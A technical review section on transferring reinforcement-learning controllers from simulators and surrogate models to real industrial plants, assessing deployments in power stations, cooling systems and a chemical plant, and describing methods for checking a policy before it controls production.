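Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, say the most common way to transfer a reinforcement-learning agent is to train it in a model and then continue training it on the plant. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2023), applies this method to an organic Rankine cycle, a small power plant that turns waste heat into electricity by boiling an organic fluid and sending the vapour through an expander. The agent sets the pump speed to control the superheat, which is how far the vapour's temperature is above the fluid's boiling point, while the supply of waste heat fluctuates.

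The team collected 10,000 readings while a PI controller (a PID controller without the rate-of-change term) ran the system. They changed the set-point at random every 100 seconds so that the data covered more conditions than ordinary operation. They used the first 8,000 readings to train the surrogate, a neural network with a memory of earlier readings. After training in the surrogate, the agent continued learning on what they call the actual system. It earned high rewards there within a few episodes, whereas agents that started from scratch needed thousands of episodes and still ended with lower rewards. Each result is an average of three training runs. The finished controller followed set-point changes faster than a well-tuned PI controller, with almost no overshoot.

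The actual system in these results was probably itself a simulation. The paper models the plant with equations and describes no physical equipment. It also argues that learning from scratch on a real plant would be too dangerous and expensive, yet it reports several thousand episodes of learning from scratch on the actual system. If the plant was simulated, the experiment belongs with those in which a detailed simulator replaces the machine. In either case, the paper doesn't report how the agent scored on the actual system before it began to adapt, so the loss caused by the surrogate is unknown.

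The study tested four levels of exploration during the adaptation stage, set by the variance of the agent's random actions. The largest variance, 0.35, gave the worst result, while 0.05 led to slow learning and a clearly lower final reward than 0.1 or 0.2. A factory would have to find the right level while making real products, and each bad choice would cost money.

### When the machine moves differently

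Researchers can also compare a simulator with a machine by running the same task on both and measuring how their movements differ. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models interpret data from industrial robots, includes such a comparison for 1,155 pairs of real and simulated episodes. The joint angles differed by 3.65 degrees on average, the tool position by 13.16 mm and the motor currents by 0.83 amperes. *FactoryNet* (2026), which describes the larger data set behind the benchmark, notes that these simulations used an older version of the software and a different gripper from the one in the laboratory. The position errors are therefore probably larger than a matched simulator would produce.

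None of these figures measures the sim-to-real gap in return, because a scripted controller moved the robot and there was no learned policy or reward. How much return a given position error would lose also depends on the task. An error of 13 mm may not matter when a robot drops boxes into a wide bin, but it makes the robot miss every time when inserting a peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. A policy might also correct a constant offset of 13 mm if it can measure the tool's position, but not if it moves to a memorised position without feedback.

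The error in motor current may matter more than it seems to. FactoryNet trained a model on simulated data to recognise which stage of a task a robot was in. On real robots, the model performed about two-thirds as well as one trained on real data. An uncalibrated simulator gave no detectable signal for faults. Motor current was the channel that best revealed faults, and calibrating the simulator to reproduce it made one type, a wrong payload, detectable on the real robot. A policy that has to notice a jam or a heavy part from the current would therefore learn little in the uncalibrated simulator, even if the simulated arm moved realistically.

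Even for one robot, the performance gap between simulation and hardware depends on what engineers measure. In *DeepInsight II* (2026), a robot following reference motions had a joint-position error about 22% larger on hardware than in simulation. Its joint-velocity error was less than 2% larger, and its jerk, or abruptness of motion, was 20% lower.

A close match between simulated and real task scores can also be misleading if the policies were not trained in the simulator. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports that scores for 22 combinations of robot and task differed by only 0.04 on average between simulation and reality, with a correlation of 0.97. But at least the newer policies in that comparison had learned from real robot data and never trained in the simulator, so they had no opportunity to exploit its errors. The agreement shows that the simulator can score such policies accurately.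 A policy trained for millions of steps to maximize its score in the same simulator could show a much larger gap.

### Why did the printer succeed where the game failed?

The two policies received very different inputs. The Breakout agent learned from raw images, so even a little blur changed its whole input. The printing policy instead received a map of the ink's height, which software computed from the camera's picture. Height means the same thing in the simulator and on the printer. The policy's commands were also general, a speed and an offset, and the printer's own control system turned them into motion.

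Timing also differed. The printing policy issues eight commands per second and computes each one in less than four milliseconds. The nozzle moves at most 2 mm per second, so it travels no more than a quarter of a millimetre between commands, and a short delay does little harm. The full game system kept running while the agent decided, although the agent had always had unlimited time in training. The mobile robots had problems when commands came faster than new measurements. The scheduling experiment by Hoss and Klarmann found a similar weakness without a learned policy, which suggests that timing deserves as much attention in a simulator as physics.

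The printing policy's training had also included disturbances measured on the real machine. By contrast, the agent for sheet-metal bending underestimated the springback of copper and could not correct the error during the bend.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanations are right. They also measure success differently. Piovarči and colleagues asked whether the policy beat a fixed path, while Zhou and colleagues asked how much of a very high simulated score remained on the physical machine. Changing one feature on the same machine would be more informative. For example, software could extract the positions of the ball and paddle from the camera image and give those to the Breakout agent in place of pixels. If its score recovered, raw images would be the main cause of the loss.

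### Few trials, and perhaps missing failures

The physical evidence so far consists of 22 printed slices, seven minutes of driving, a few hundred games and some bent sheets, all from short tests under controlled conditions. A printer that works for an afternoon has not been tested with a clogged nozzle, material from a new supplier or a summer heatwave. Only longer trials in running plants can show how a policy performs under those conditions.

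Only the game platform included agents trained on the real system. Without such agents for comparison, engineers can measure a shortfall but cannot tell whether a better model would remove it or whether the task is harder on the machine. Training on the real system is slow even for a game, where one agent took 19 days, and it would be unsafe for many processes. A practical substitute is to carefully tune a conventional controller on the same machine and compare its performance with the learned controller's.

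Published results may also be better than the average attempt. Zhou and colleagues could publish an almost total failure because the purpose of their platform was to measure failure. Researchers who propose a new controller have less reason to publish a failed test, and a company may have a reason to keep one secret. Suppose 20 teams try a transfer and 10 succeed. If all the successes are published but only one in five failures is, readers see 10 successes and 2 failures, a success rate of 83% instead of 50%. Nobody knows the real proportions for industrial reinforcement learning. Final project reports can be a better place to look for failures than journal articles, since they often cover all of the work. Peterek and Paranjape's final report, for example, includes the failure with the leaf springs.

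## What have running plants shown?

Trials in running plants can last for months or years, but a plant cannot run the same day twice to compare the new policy with the existing controller. Engineers can measure how one performs but must estimate how the other would have performed. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how they make that estimate.

### An hour of better combustion

Operators of a coal-fired power station adjust dozens of valves and baffles to burn the coal as completely as possible. Modern units already reach 90% to 94% efficiency, but another half a percentage point can save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of the same name that advises operators at four large power stations in China.

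The team fitted a simulator to one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors. They left out older data because the equipment had since changed. The simulator is a neural network whose structure follows the coal through grinding, burning and steam production. They trained the policy on both real records and simulated steps, using a method that penalises simulated steps where data are sparse. A screen shows the policy's recommended settings next to the current ones, and an operator makes the changes.

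The plant tests compared efficiency before and after operators adopted the recommendations. They generally lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, though one at Langfang ran for just over two hours. The table gives the largest rise in efficiency above the starting value.

| Power station | Load (MW) | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
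| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

Each of the six positive results is the largest rise above a starting value, which can never be negative. Random fluctuation would produce a gain on this measure even if the policy had no effect. Suppose efficiency varies around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and an hour contains 20 independent readings. The highest reading will then be about 0.37 points above the average, which is more than the smallest gain in the table. The average over the final half hour would have been a fairer measure.

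Other readings suggest that something did change. In the 200 MW test at Langfang, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney. In the 300 MW test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But engineers often calculate a boiler's efficiency from these losses, so the readings may not be independent evidence.

A real improvement could also have other causes. The coal may have changed, or the operators may have paid closer attention because it was a test. If the team started when combustion was unusually poor, efficiency would probably have risen anyway. And an hour is too short to reveal slow effects, such as ash building up on the boiler walls.

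A parallel control would help with most of these problems. A station with a second, similar unit burning the same coal could leave that unit under ordinary operation. A station without one could use the recommendations only on alternate days. If daily average efficiency varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 30 days with the recommendations and 30 without would measure the difference with a standard error of about 0.13 points, which is enough to detect a lasting gain of 0.4 points.

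The tests also measure the policy and the operator together, since an operator can decline a bad recommendation. Zhan and colleagues do not report a predicted gain to compare with the measured one, so the gap between simulated and real performance is unknown.

### Alternating days in two cooling plants

Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and the building-controls supplier Trane ran a much better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two plants that chill water to cool buildings. One serves part of a university campus, and the other serves a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

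The program, which had no simulator to train in, uses ten neural networks fitted to plant records to predict energy use over the next 15 minutes for any proposed combination of settings. Every five minutes, it compares up to 100,000 combinations and usually picks the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and a penalty for disagreement among the networks. The networks therefore serve as a surrogate for the plant, and the search, like training in a surrogate, can favor settings whose energy use the networks underestimate.

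The program and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The program used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. At the site with published figures on operating limits, it stayed within them about as often as the rule-based controller. The rule-based controller was a fair baseline because engineers had tuned it while preparing the buildings for the trial.

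Alternating the controllers daily matters because cooling demand changes with the season. Suppose demand falls by 1% a week through the autumn. If the old controller runs for six weeks and the new one for the next six, the new one will appear to save about 6% even if it changes nothing. If they alternate daily, the apparent saving is less than 0.2%.

The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. A plant that runs near full capacity all summer might save less. In one trial, the savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned from more data, that software fixes had helped or that autumn weather had left more room for improvement. They could not separate these effects because testing each change on its own would have taken longer than the trial allowed. The 9% and 13% savings were therefore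 measured while engineers were still fixing the program, and it may do better or worse when left alone.

### Good predictions that ignored the controls

The cooling trials also revealed a fault that ordinary accuracy tests miss. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings stayed the same throughout its records. Networks trained on those records learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and the load, often without using the settings. Their predictions were accurate, but networks that didn't use the settings predicted the same energy use for every setting, so they were no help in choosing one.

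The engineers found the fault by changing one setting in a network's input and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as they expected. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. To make the networks respond to such changes, the team cut the 176 available measurements to 50. They accepted that this sometimes increased the prediction error in return for more realistic effects. Kong and Fresca found a similar mismatch in one of their surrogates for the rotating cylinders.

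Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of running water pumps affected energy use. To fix this, the team discarded the old controller's records, though there were about ten times as many of them, and trained only on data from days when the program controlled the plant. The program had varied the settings much more than the old controller had, partly because it deliberately tried less certain options 5% of the time. A plant that takes a reading every five minutes collects only about 300 such records a day.

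Drifting sensors caused a different problem. At times, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The program learned to set the chiller to 47 °F when the limit in the pipe was 45 °F, because the water would reach the pipe at 45 °F. This saved energy, but once a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would make the water too warm. The networks retrained every day, which should limit how long such an error lasts, while a policy trained once in a fixed simulator would keep making it.

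### Server rooms with and without a simulator

Data centres have become the main place to test learned controllers for cooling, though most of the research still uses only simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control. Eighteen used simulation alone, and five included a physical test or a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

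One of the larger deployments also avoided simulators. It was led by Zhan, who had also led the work on DeepThermal. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues argue that simulators of server rooms are difficult to calibrate and leave large sim-to-real gaps. They instead used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded data, and added a model of heat flow to help the policy generalise beyond the narrow range of the records.

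The policy directly set the fans and cold-water valves of the air-cooling units in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Over about 2,000 hours of tests, the units used 14% to 21% less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than they did under the existing PID controllers. The cold aisles, which supply air to the servers, never exceeded their temperature limit.

The comparisons are longer than DeepThermal's but less careful than those in the Google and Trane trials. The team matched periods with similar server loads. The PID controllers ran on 5 and 6 May, and the policy ran at similar hours on the next three days, with savings of 14% to 18%. The 21% figure comes from comparing a day in November with the PID results from May, so a change of season could account for part of it. In a longer test, the policy ran for two weeks and the PID controllers for the following two. This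 test showed that the policy could run steadily, but the controller changed only once, so anything else that changed at the same time would also affect the result.

The ratio also covers only part of the cooling system. In one room, the air-cooling units drew about 24 kW under PID control while the servers drew about 555 kW, so a 21% saving equals about 1% of the servers' energy use. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly more, which shifts some work to the chillers outside the room. The ratio does not include the extra energy this uses, although the reward penalized opening the valves and the team expected the extra energy use to be marginal.

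A policy trained in a physics simulator has directly set the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions since 2021, according to Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). On average, it reduced the energy use of the supply fans by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within the specified range. This result is a counterexample to Zhan and colleagues' statement that policies trained in simulators have had hardly any success in real data centres.

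Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a 20% saving takes only about 7% less air. The policy could therefore save a lot of energy while staying close to the existing settings, which made the task easier to learn in an imperfect simulator. Meta (2022) had tested the simulator on 24 random dates in 2021 and found an average error of 1.3 °F in the supply air temperature. The test covered a wide range of weather, but it did not measure how well the simulator predicts the effect of a change in airflow.

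Meta compares the policy's airflow with the old controller's set-point at the same moment, which removes differences in weather and server load. It does not describe a trial that alternates the two controllers. However, the old controller calculates its set-point partly from the temperature near the servers. If the new policy keeps the servers slightly warmer, that set-point may be higher than it would have been if the old controller had been running the whole time. The comparison would then overstate the saving.

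### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented industrial case of a simulator-trained policy directly controlling production is at a synthetic-rubber company's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR owned the plant at the time of the first test, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic controllers had not managed to do both.

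The control-systems company Yokogawa trained a policy in OmegaLand, a plant simulator from one of its subsidiaries. According to Yokogawa (2022), the plant model came from the actual plant's design information. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade-magazine report that Yokogawa sponsored, says the team built the simulator with actual plant data. Both accounts can be true if the engineers used operating data to adjust a model based on the design.

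In the published accounts, engineers checked the policy more than the simulator. They examined the policy's decisions on past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then on live data, with experienced operators judging its instructions. For six months, operators manually entered the recommendations they accepted. None of the accounts includes information on how closely the simulator's predictions matched the column's behavior.

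The policy then controlled the valves for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never had to take over manually, and all the product met the specification. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators phoned a manager several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. Unexpected moves can be a sign of model exploitation, but no resulting fault was reported.

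Yokogawa (2023) reported that, over about a year of use, the policy had coped with outdoor temperature swings of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. The 40% covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam. Like DeepThermal's result, it comes from a before-and-after comparison, but over a much longer period, and a different season or feedstock would less easily explain a change of 40% than one of half a percentage point. A full account of how the companies calculated the figure would still be useful, since every source was either published or sponsored by Yokogawa.

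It is also unclear how robust the original policy was. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the later case study says that a new, more stable version, which Yokogawa had revised using data from the first run, went into use after the shutdown, in April 2022. Most of the long record may therefore come from a policy that had already been revised using data from the real column.

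That record now covers more than four years without model-related problems, according to the ENEOS engineer whose talk Control Global describes. This is much stronger evidence than the first test. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one rule out, at 95% confidence, only average rates higher than one failure every 12 days. Four years without one would rule out rates higher than one about every 16 months.

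The column also suited reinforcement learning in two ways. The policy controls only two valves, receives frequent measurements and can correct a level that starts to drift. It also replaced manual adjustments in a task that conventional controllers had not solved, so there was a lot to gain. ENEOS chose the column for this reason and kept PID control where it already worked well. A press line whose settings experts have refined for years offers neither advantage.

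### Scheduling research without a factory in continuous use

Yokkaichi is an exception even within manufacturing. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt, 2026) reviewed 196 studies from 2018 to 2024 and sorted them by how close they came to industrial use. Most of these studies deal with decisions such as which job a machine should do next, rather than with valves or temperatures.

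| Where the policy was tested | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation with synthetic data | about 87% |
| Simulation with real industrial data | about 10% |
| Simulation and a physical testbed | about 3% |
| Sustained control of a live production system | none |

The 3% amounts to about six studies. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it would miss a factory that uses such a policy but hasn't published a paper. The Yokkaichi column also falls outside the review's subject.

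Many of the reviewed studies report large improvements. One found 24.2% more throughput than with conventional scheduling, and another found costs 5% lower than with experienced planners' past decisions. No study reached sustained live control, so these figures don't measure the gains a policy would bring over months on a real line. Mayerhoff and Schmidt warn that a policy may get strong results because it fits its simulator well, particularly when the simulator leaves out noise, delays and missing data.

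The review also lists obstacles that have little to do with learning algorithms. Companies restrict access to their data, and the same event can have different meanings in different software systems. A policy needs a reliable connection to the machines and someone accountable for its decisions. Several of these obstacles kept the pinion policy at ESW from ever controlling the press.

### Has a policy made a production line worse?

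There appears to be no documented case in which a surrogate-trained policy ran a production line and did worse than the controller it replaced. The evidence for that outcome comes from simulations, such as Feng's turbine benchmark and Kong and Fresca's work on cylinders.

The closest industrial case is Schomäcker's leaf springs, for which the recommendations did not work, but no policy controlled that line. On a test installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit, Zhan, Zhu and their colleagues compared their data-centre policy with several others. Two of the other learned controllers used less energy but let the air get too warm. They show how a policy can improve one part of the reward while reducing safety, though a bad surrogate was not the cause, because they had learned without a simulator. The team built the installation because operators of a commercial data centre would not tolerate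 such violations, which is one reason failures rarely happen in production.

Plants have other ways to stop a bad policy before it runs long enough to produce a record of poor results. DeepThermal's operators can ignore its advice, and ENEOS's operators can switch the AI off. In the Google and Trane trials, control returned to the old rules automatically if the program broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. These safeguards protect the plant, but they also make it more likely that a project with a poor policy will be abandoned before anyone measures the loss.

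A smaller loss could go unnoticed. If a policy reduces yield by half a percentage point and nobody alternates it with the old controller, engineers may attribute the decline to raw material or equipment wear. Of the deployments described here, only the Google and Trane trials used a design that could reliably detect a gain or loss of a few per cent.

Selective publication can hide failures in plants as well as in hardware tests. Suppose ten plants install reinforcement-learning policies, each policy has a 30% chance of doing worse than the old controller, and one failure in five becomes public. The chance that no failure becomes public is $0.94^{10}$, or about 54%. If every failure became public, it would be about 3%. Because few plants have deployed these policies and failures can go unpublished, the absence of reported failures is compatible with a failure rate that factory managers would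 find unacceptable.

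## How can a policy be checked before it controls the line?

Engineers can test a policy against plant records, in a second model, alongside the existing controller or in short live trials. Cost and risk rise roughly in that order, so starting with the earlier tests lets engineers reject a bad policy before the more expensive and riskier ones. Scoring the policy in the surrogate it trained in adds no cost, but it is nearly worthless because the score looks good whether or not the policy works on the line.

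### Scoring a policy in its own surrogate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control of Material Thickness*, Dippel, Lisitsa and Peng (2023) wanted a program to keep a manufactured material at a target thickness. They had no simulator and PID controllers were not viable, so they fitted a neural network to records of experts running the process and trained an agent using that network. In the abstract, they report that the agent's policy reached the target thickness within an acceptable range, but they mention no trial on the real process. If the network also supplied the thicknesses in the test, the result shows that the agent learned to control the network, and a policy that exploited an error in the network would have passed too.

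This is a bigger concern when the records come from experts, because they keep the thickness close to its target and the network has few examples of what happens further away. In experiments by Cestero and colleagues, surrogates fitted only to an expert's data were among the least accurate.

Testing from new starting points, as in the pinion study, shows whether the policy works in unfamiliar situations inside the model, but not whether the model is accurate. In the earlier example with twenty settings, a circular test would almost always have approved a change for the worse.

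### Where and when is the surrogate wrong?

The easiest useful check is to break down the model's error on held-back data by operating region. Suppose 980 of 1,000 held-back rows come from the usual temperature range and have an average error of 0.5 points, while 20 come from higher temperatures and have an average error of 5 points. An engineer who saw only the overall average of 0.59 points would not know that the model is much less accurate when a policy runs the process hotter.

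A stricter test holds back a whole region of the data. Engineers fit the surrogate without the hottest runs, or without one of the products, and then check how well it predicts the data they left out. Test rows chosen at random have close neighbours in the training data, so they don't test the surrogate on the unfamiliar conditions a new policy may create.

Engineers can similarly split the data by date, fitting the surrogate to data up to June and testing it separately on July, August and each later month. If the average error grows from 0.5 points in the first month to 1.5 in the sixth, they also learn roughly how often the surrogate needs new data.

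Neither split removes the operators' habits from the records. The surrogate in the damp-material example, which had the effect of temperature backwards, would pass both tests as long as those habits stayed the same.

### Predictions near a threshold

Some errors matter only if they change a decision. In *AI-Based Assembly Line Optimization in Aeronautics*, Saadi, Bernier and colleagues (2025) studied this at an Airbus Helicopters workshop that assembles gearboxes and rotor heads. The workshop's simulation takes about four days to evaluate 20 configurations of staff, stations and other resources. A neural network trained on simulated results evaluates one configuration in under a second.

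The most important output is customer satisfaction, which measures on-time delivery. The company risks contract penalties if it falls below 90%. Airbus requires 90% of the network's satisfaction predictions to fall within a 5% margin of error, but only 53% did. Saadi and colleagues point out that much of this error is harmless. For example, if the network predicts 20% satisfaction for a configuration that would reach 80%, planners reject the configuration either way because both figures are below 90%.

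They therefore counted how often the network wrongly predicted whether a configuration's satisfaction would be above or below 90%. It was wrong in 105 of 8,180 cases, an accuracy of 98.7%. Of the 2,068 configurations that it predicted would pass, 48 failed in the simulation. The predictions were less reliable when satisfaction was between 80% and 95%.

Unfortunately, an optimiser is likely to end up there, because extra staff and stations cost money and the cheapest configuration that meets a 90% target will usually sit just above 90%. The accuracy figure also depends on how common good configurations are. About a quarter of the 8,180 cases really passed, and the network wrongly passed 0.8% of the others. A search might try 6,000 configurations, about as many as the genetic algorithm in the study, of which only 60 are good. With the same error rates, the network would pass about 58 good configurations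 and 47 bad ones.

The study used no reinforcement learning, but an agent that trains against a quality limit would face the same problem. The remedy here is to run the 20 most promising configurations through the full simulation, which takes only four days.

### Letting the surrogate run on its own predictions

One-step tests are too easy to pass when a process is slow, because the surrogate's errors can be small at first and grow over many steps. Suppose a furnace is 10 °C too hot and 99% of the deviation remains after each minute, but the surrogate predicts that 97% remains. After one minute, the true deviation is 9.9 °C and the surrogate predicts 9.7 °C. If the sensor has random noise of 1 °C, this mistake raises the typical prediction error from 1 °C to only 1.02 °C. After 30 minutes, the furnace is still 7.4 °C too hot, but the surrogate predicts 4.0 °C.

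Engineers can find such errors by starting the surrogate from a recorded state, feeding it the recorded actions and letting it run on its own predictions for the length of a training episode. Comparing the result with a trivial model that always predicts no change also helps. In the furnace example, the trivial model is off by only 0.1 °C after one minute, which is a smaller error than the surrogate's. A high one-step R² on a slow process is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is accurate.

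There is some evidence that longer tests are more informative. In the power-grid study by Cestero and colleagues, error over whole episodes was a better guide to how well the resulting policy performed than one-step accuracy was.

A long test can also understate a surrogate's accuracy, because an unrecorded disturbance will make even a perfect model's predictions diverge from the recorded data. The test does not cover the sequences of actions that a new policy would choose, because the recorded actions come from the existing controller.

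### Does the surrogate rank policies correctly?

A factory choosing between policies can tolerate errors in predicted returns as long as the best policy has the highest prediction. Testing the ranking directly also avoids the objective mismatch between predicting well and controlling well. The test requires several policies whose real returns are known, but most plants have at most a few old recipes or controller settings, so much of the evidence comes from robots.

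*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes three measures of agreement. Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated scores follow the real ones along a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order, so it treats a mix-up between two nearly equal policies like any other. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the mistake into account. With $R_i$ and $S_i$ for the real and simulated scores of policy $i$, and $N$ policies, it is

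$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose policies A, B and C yield 92.0%, 91.8% and 88.0% on the real line. If the simulator swaps A and B in its ranking, the Spearman correlation is 0.5 and the MMRV is 0.13 points. If it swaps B and C, the Spearman correlation is still 0.5, but the MMRV rises to 2.5 points. Even the MMRV can be a poor guide for a factory that installs only the top-ranked policy, because swapping A and B lowers the factory's yield by 0.2 points, while swapping B and C has no effect on it.

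A simulation can rank policies correctly even when their scores have large errors. *DREAM* (2026) tested three robot policies on two tasks, both on the real robot and in a simulation reconstructed from the real scene. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case, but the policies ranked in the same order. An error that lowers every policy's score by a similar amount has little effect on their ranking.

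In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies also scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons, a result that guessing would match only about 2% of the time. But a policy with a large lead in simulation can still be worse in reality. In the ninth comparison, the two policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real attempts, but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. Choosing the wrong policy would have lowered the real success rate by only five percentage points.

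Simulators learned from data vary much more. *BWM* (2026) compares the scores that six of them gave the same five robot policies with the scores from an established simulator. The correlations range from 0.48 to 0.99. With only five policies, however, unrelated scores would give a correlation above 0.8 about one time in twenty. The policies also differed in ability by design, which makes them easier to rank than a set of well-tuned candidates.

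All of this may be too optimistic if the policy was also trained in the surrogate. In the laser-deposition study, the surrogate's rank correlation with the finite-element model fell from 0.88 on held-back track orders to 0.28 on the 32 orders produced by the policy trained in it. With only 32 orders, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.57, so the surrogate may have had no ability to rank them.

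*Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation* reports that 12 of the 32 scan orders were competitive by at least one of its preset criteria, but none beat the best order already in the finite-element data for its track count. The best orders in the data came from a separate search that combined the surrogate with finite-element results. The surrogate was still somewhat useful for picking candidates, but an engineer who trusted its ranking without the final check would have overestimated the policy.

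A ranking test should therefore include policies trained in the surrogate. Engineers can save the policy at several stages of training and score each version in the more detailed model. If the surrogate's score keeps rising while the detailed model's score falls, the agent has started to exploit errors in the surrogate, and an earlier version is the better choice.

### A second model with different errors

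A second model is more useful the more its errors differ from the surrogate's. Suppose engineers rescore the winner of the twenty settings with a second model that is no more accurate than the surrogate but has independent errors. The second model will still rate the winner above the existing setting about 31% of the time, so this check catches over two-thirds of the mistakes, while rescoring with the original surrogate catches almost none.

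If the errors of the two models have a correlation of 0.5, the second model passes the bad setting about two-thirds of the time. Two neural networks fitted to the same records can easily have errors at least this correlated, because both are affected by the same noisy sensors and missing variables. A physics model and a model fitted to plant data are more likely to be wrong about different settings. The finite-element check in the laser study was only partly independent, because the surrogate had inherited any wrong material properties or heat losses from the same finite-element model.

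In DCVerse, the data-centre platform described by Zhang and colleagues, engineers train and test many policies in a digital twin and discard those that waste energy or break the limits on temperature and humidity. In the design, the twin also simulates each proposed action before the data centre carries it out, and the software replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. An expert can approve an action, change it or fall back on a cautious policy.

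In the case study, a policy that controlled the air-handling units used 3.08% less energy than a conventional set of rules, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. Neither policy broke a limit. Both savings are predictions from the twin in which the policies trained, so the test is circular. The abstract nevertheless presents this as a study of a real cooling system.

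On plant records, the twin's predictions of total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average. The predicted 4.09% saving could still be real, because an error that affects both controllers equally cancels in the comparison. It matters more how well the twin predicts the effect of changing the settings. The better policy chose colder water, which made the chillers use more energy and the pumps use less. The conventional rules did not actively adjust the water temperature. If the plant's records come from similar rules, they contain little evidence about this trade-off, and the predicted saving depends mostly on the twin's physics. Running the plant with colder water for a few days would test the twin's prediction of the trade-off.

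Zhang and colleagues also argue that picking the best of several policies guarantees a result at least as good as any one of them. That is true if the policies are compared on real returns, but comparing them on returns in the twin favours policies whose returns it overestimates. The expert's approval does not fully solve this. An experienced engineer may recognise a strange action, but the consequences shown on the screen still come from the twin.

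### Estimating a new policy's return from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates what a new policy would earn from data that another controller produced. Its basic method, importance sampling, needs no model of the process. It gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce, and less to the others. In the survey by Bloor and colleagues, each recorded run $m$ gets a weight $w_m$, and the estimate is the average of the weighted returns:

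$$w_m = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{m,t}\,|\,s_{m,t})}{\pi_0(a_{m,t}\,|\,s_{m,t})}, \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \frac{w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 + \dots + w_M G_M}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of recorded runs, $G_m$ is the return of run $m$, and $T$ is the number of steps in a run. Each fraction compares how likely the new policy $\pi$ and the old controller $\pi_0$ were to take the recorded action $a_{m,t}$ in state $s_{m,t}$.

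The estimate is right on average but can vary widely. Suppose each batch involves ten decisions between settings A and B. The old controller chose at random with equal probability, and the new policy always chooses A, for a true return of 90. On average, only one recorded batch in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ consists entirely of A. Such a batch has a weight of 1,024, and every other batch has a weight of zero. With 1,000 recorded batches, there is a 38% chance that none matches and the estimate is 0. If one matches, the estimate is about 92, and if two match, it is about 184. The standard error is 91, slightly more than the true return.

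The method works better when the two controllers are similar. If the old controller chose A 90% of the time, about 349 of the 1,000 batches would match, and the standard error would fall to 3.9. A variant called weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $M$. In this example, this means averaging the returns of the matching batches. If those returns have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.16. With equal probabilities, though, the variant would have one matching batch to average, or none.

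Bloor and colleagues name two further obstacles in process plants. Most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. A recorded run therefore gets a weight of zero if the new policy would have acted differently at any point, so the records contain no direct evidence about the change engineers want to evaluate. The method also assumes that the process has not changed since the data were recorded, but equipment wears. The survey concludes that off-policy evaluation needs more work before process engineers can rely on it.

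A plant can deal with the first obstacle by varying its settings slightly at random and logging the probability of each choice. The resulting data can only be used to evaluate policies that stay within the same small variations. If operators chose the settings, engineers have to estimate the probabilities. If the operators reacted to something nobody recorded, such as damp material, the weights calculated from those probabilities will be wrong no matter how many batches are logged.

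### Shadow running

In *shadow mode*, the new policy receives live measurements and logs what it would do, while the existing controller keeps running the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* places this step after tests on recorded data and in simulators and before any live trial. Shadow mode reveals problems that no offline test can, such as a missing signal, a wrong unit, a reading that arrives too late or a recommendation outside the machine's limits. Experienced operators can also review each recommendation and raise objections.

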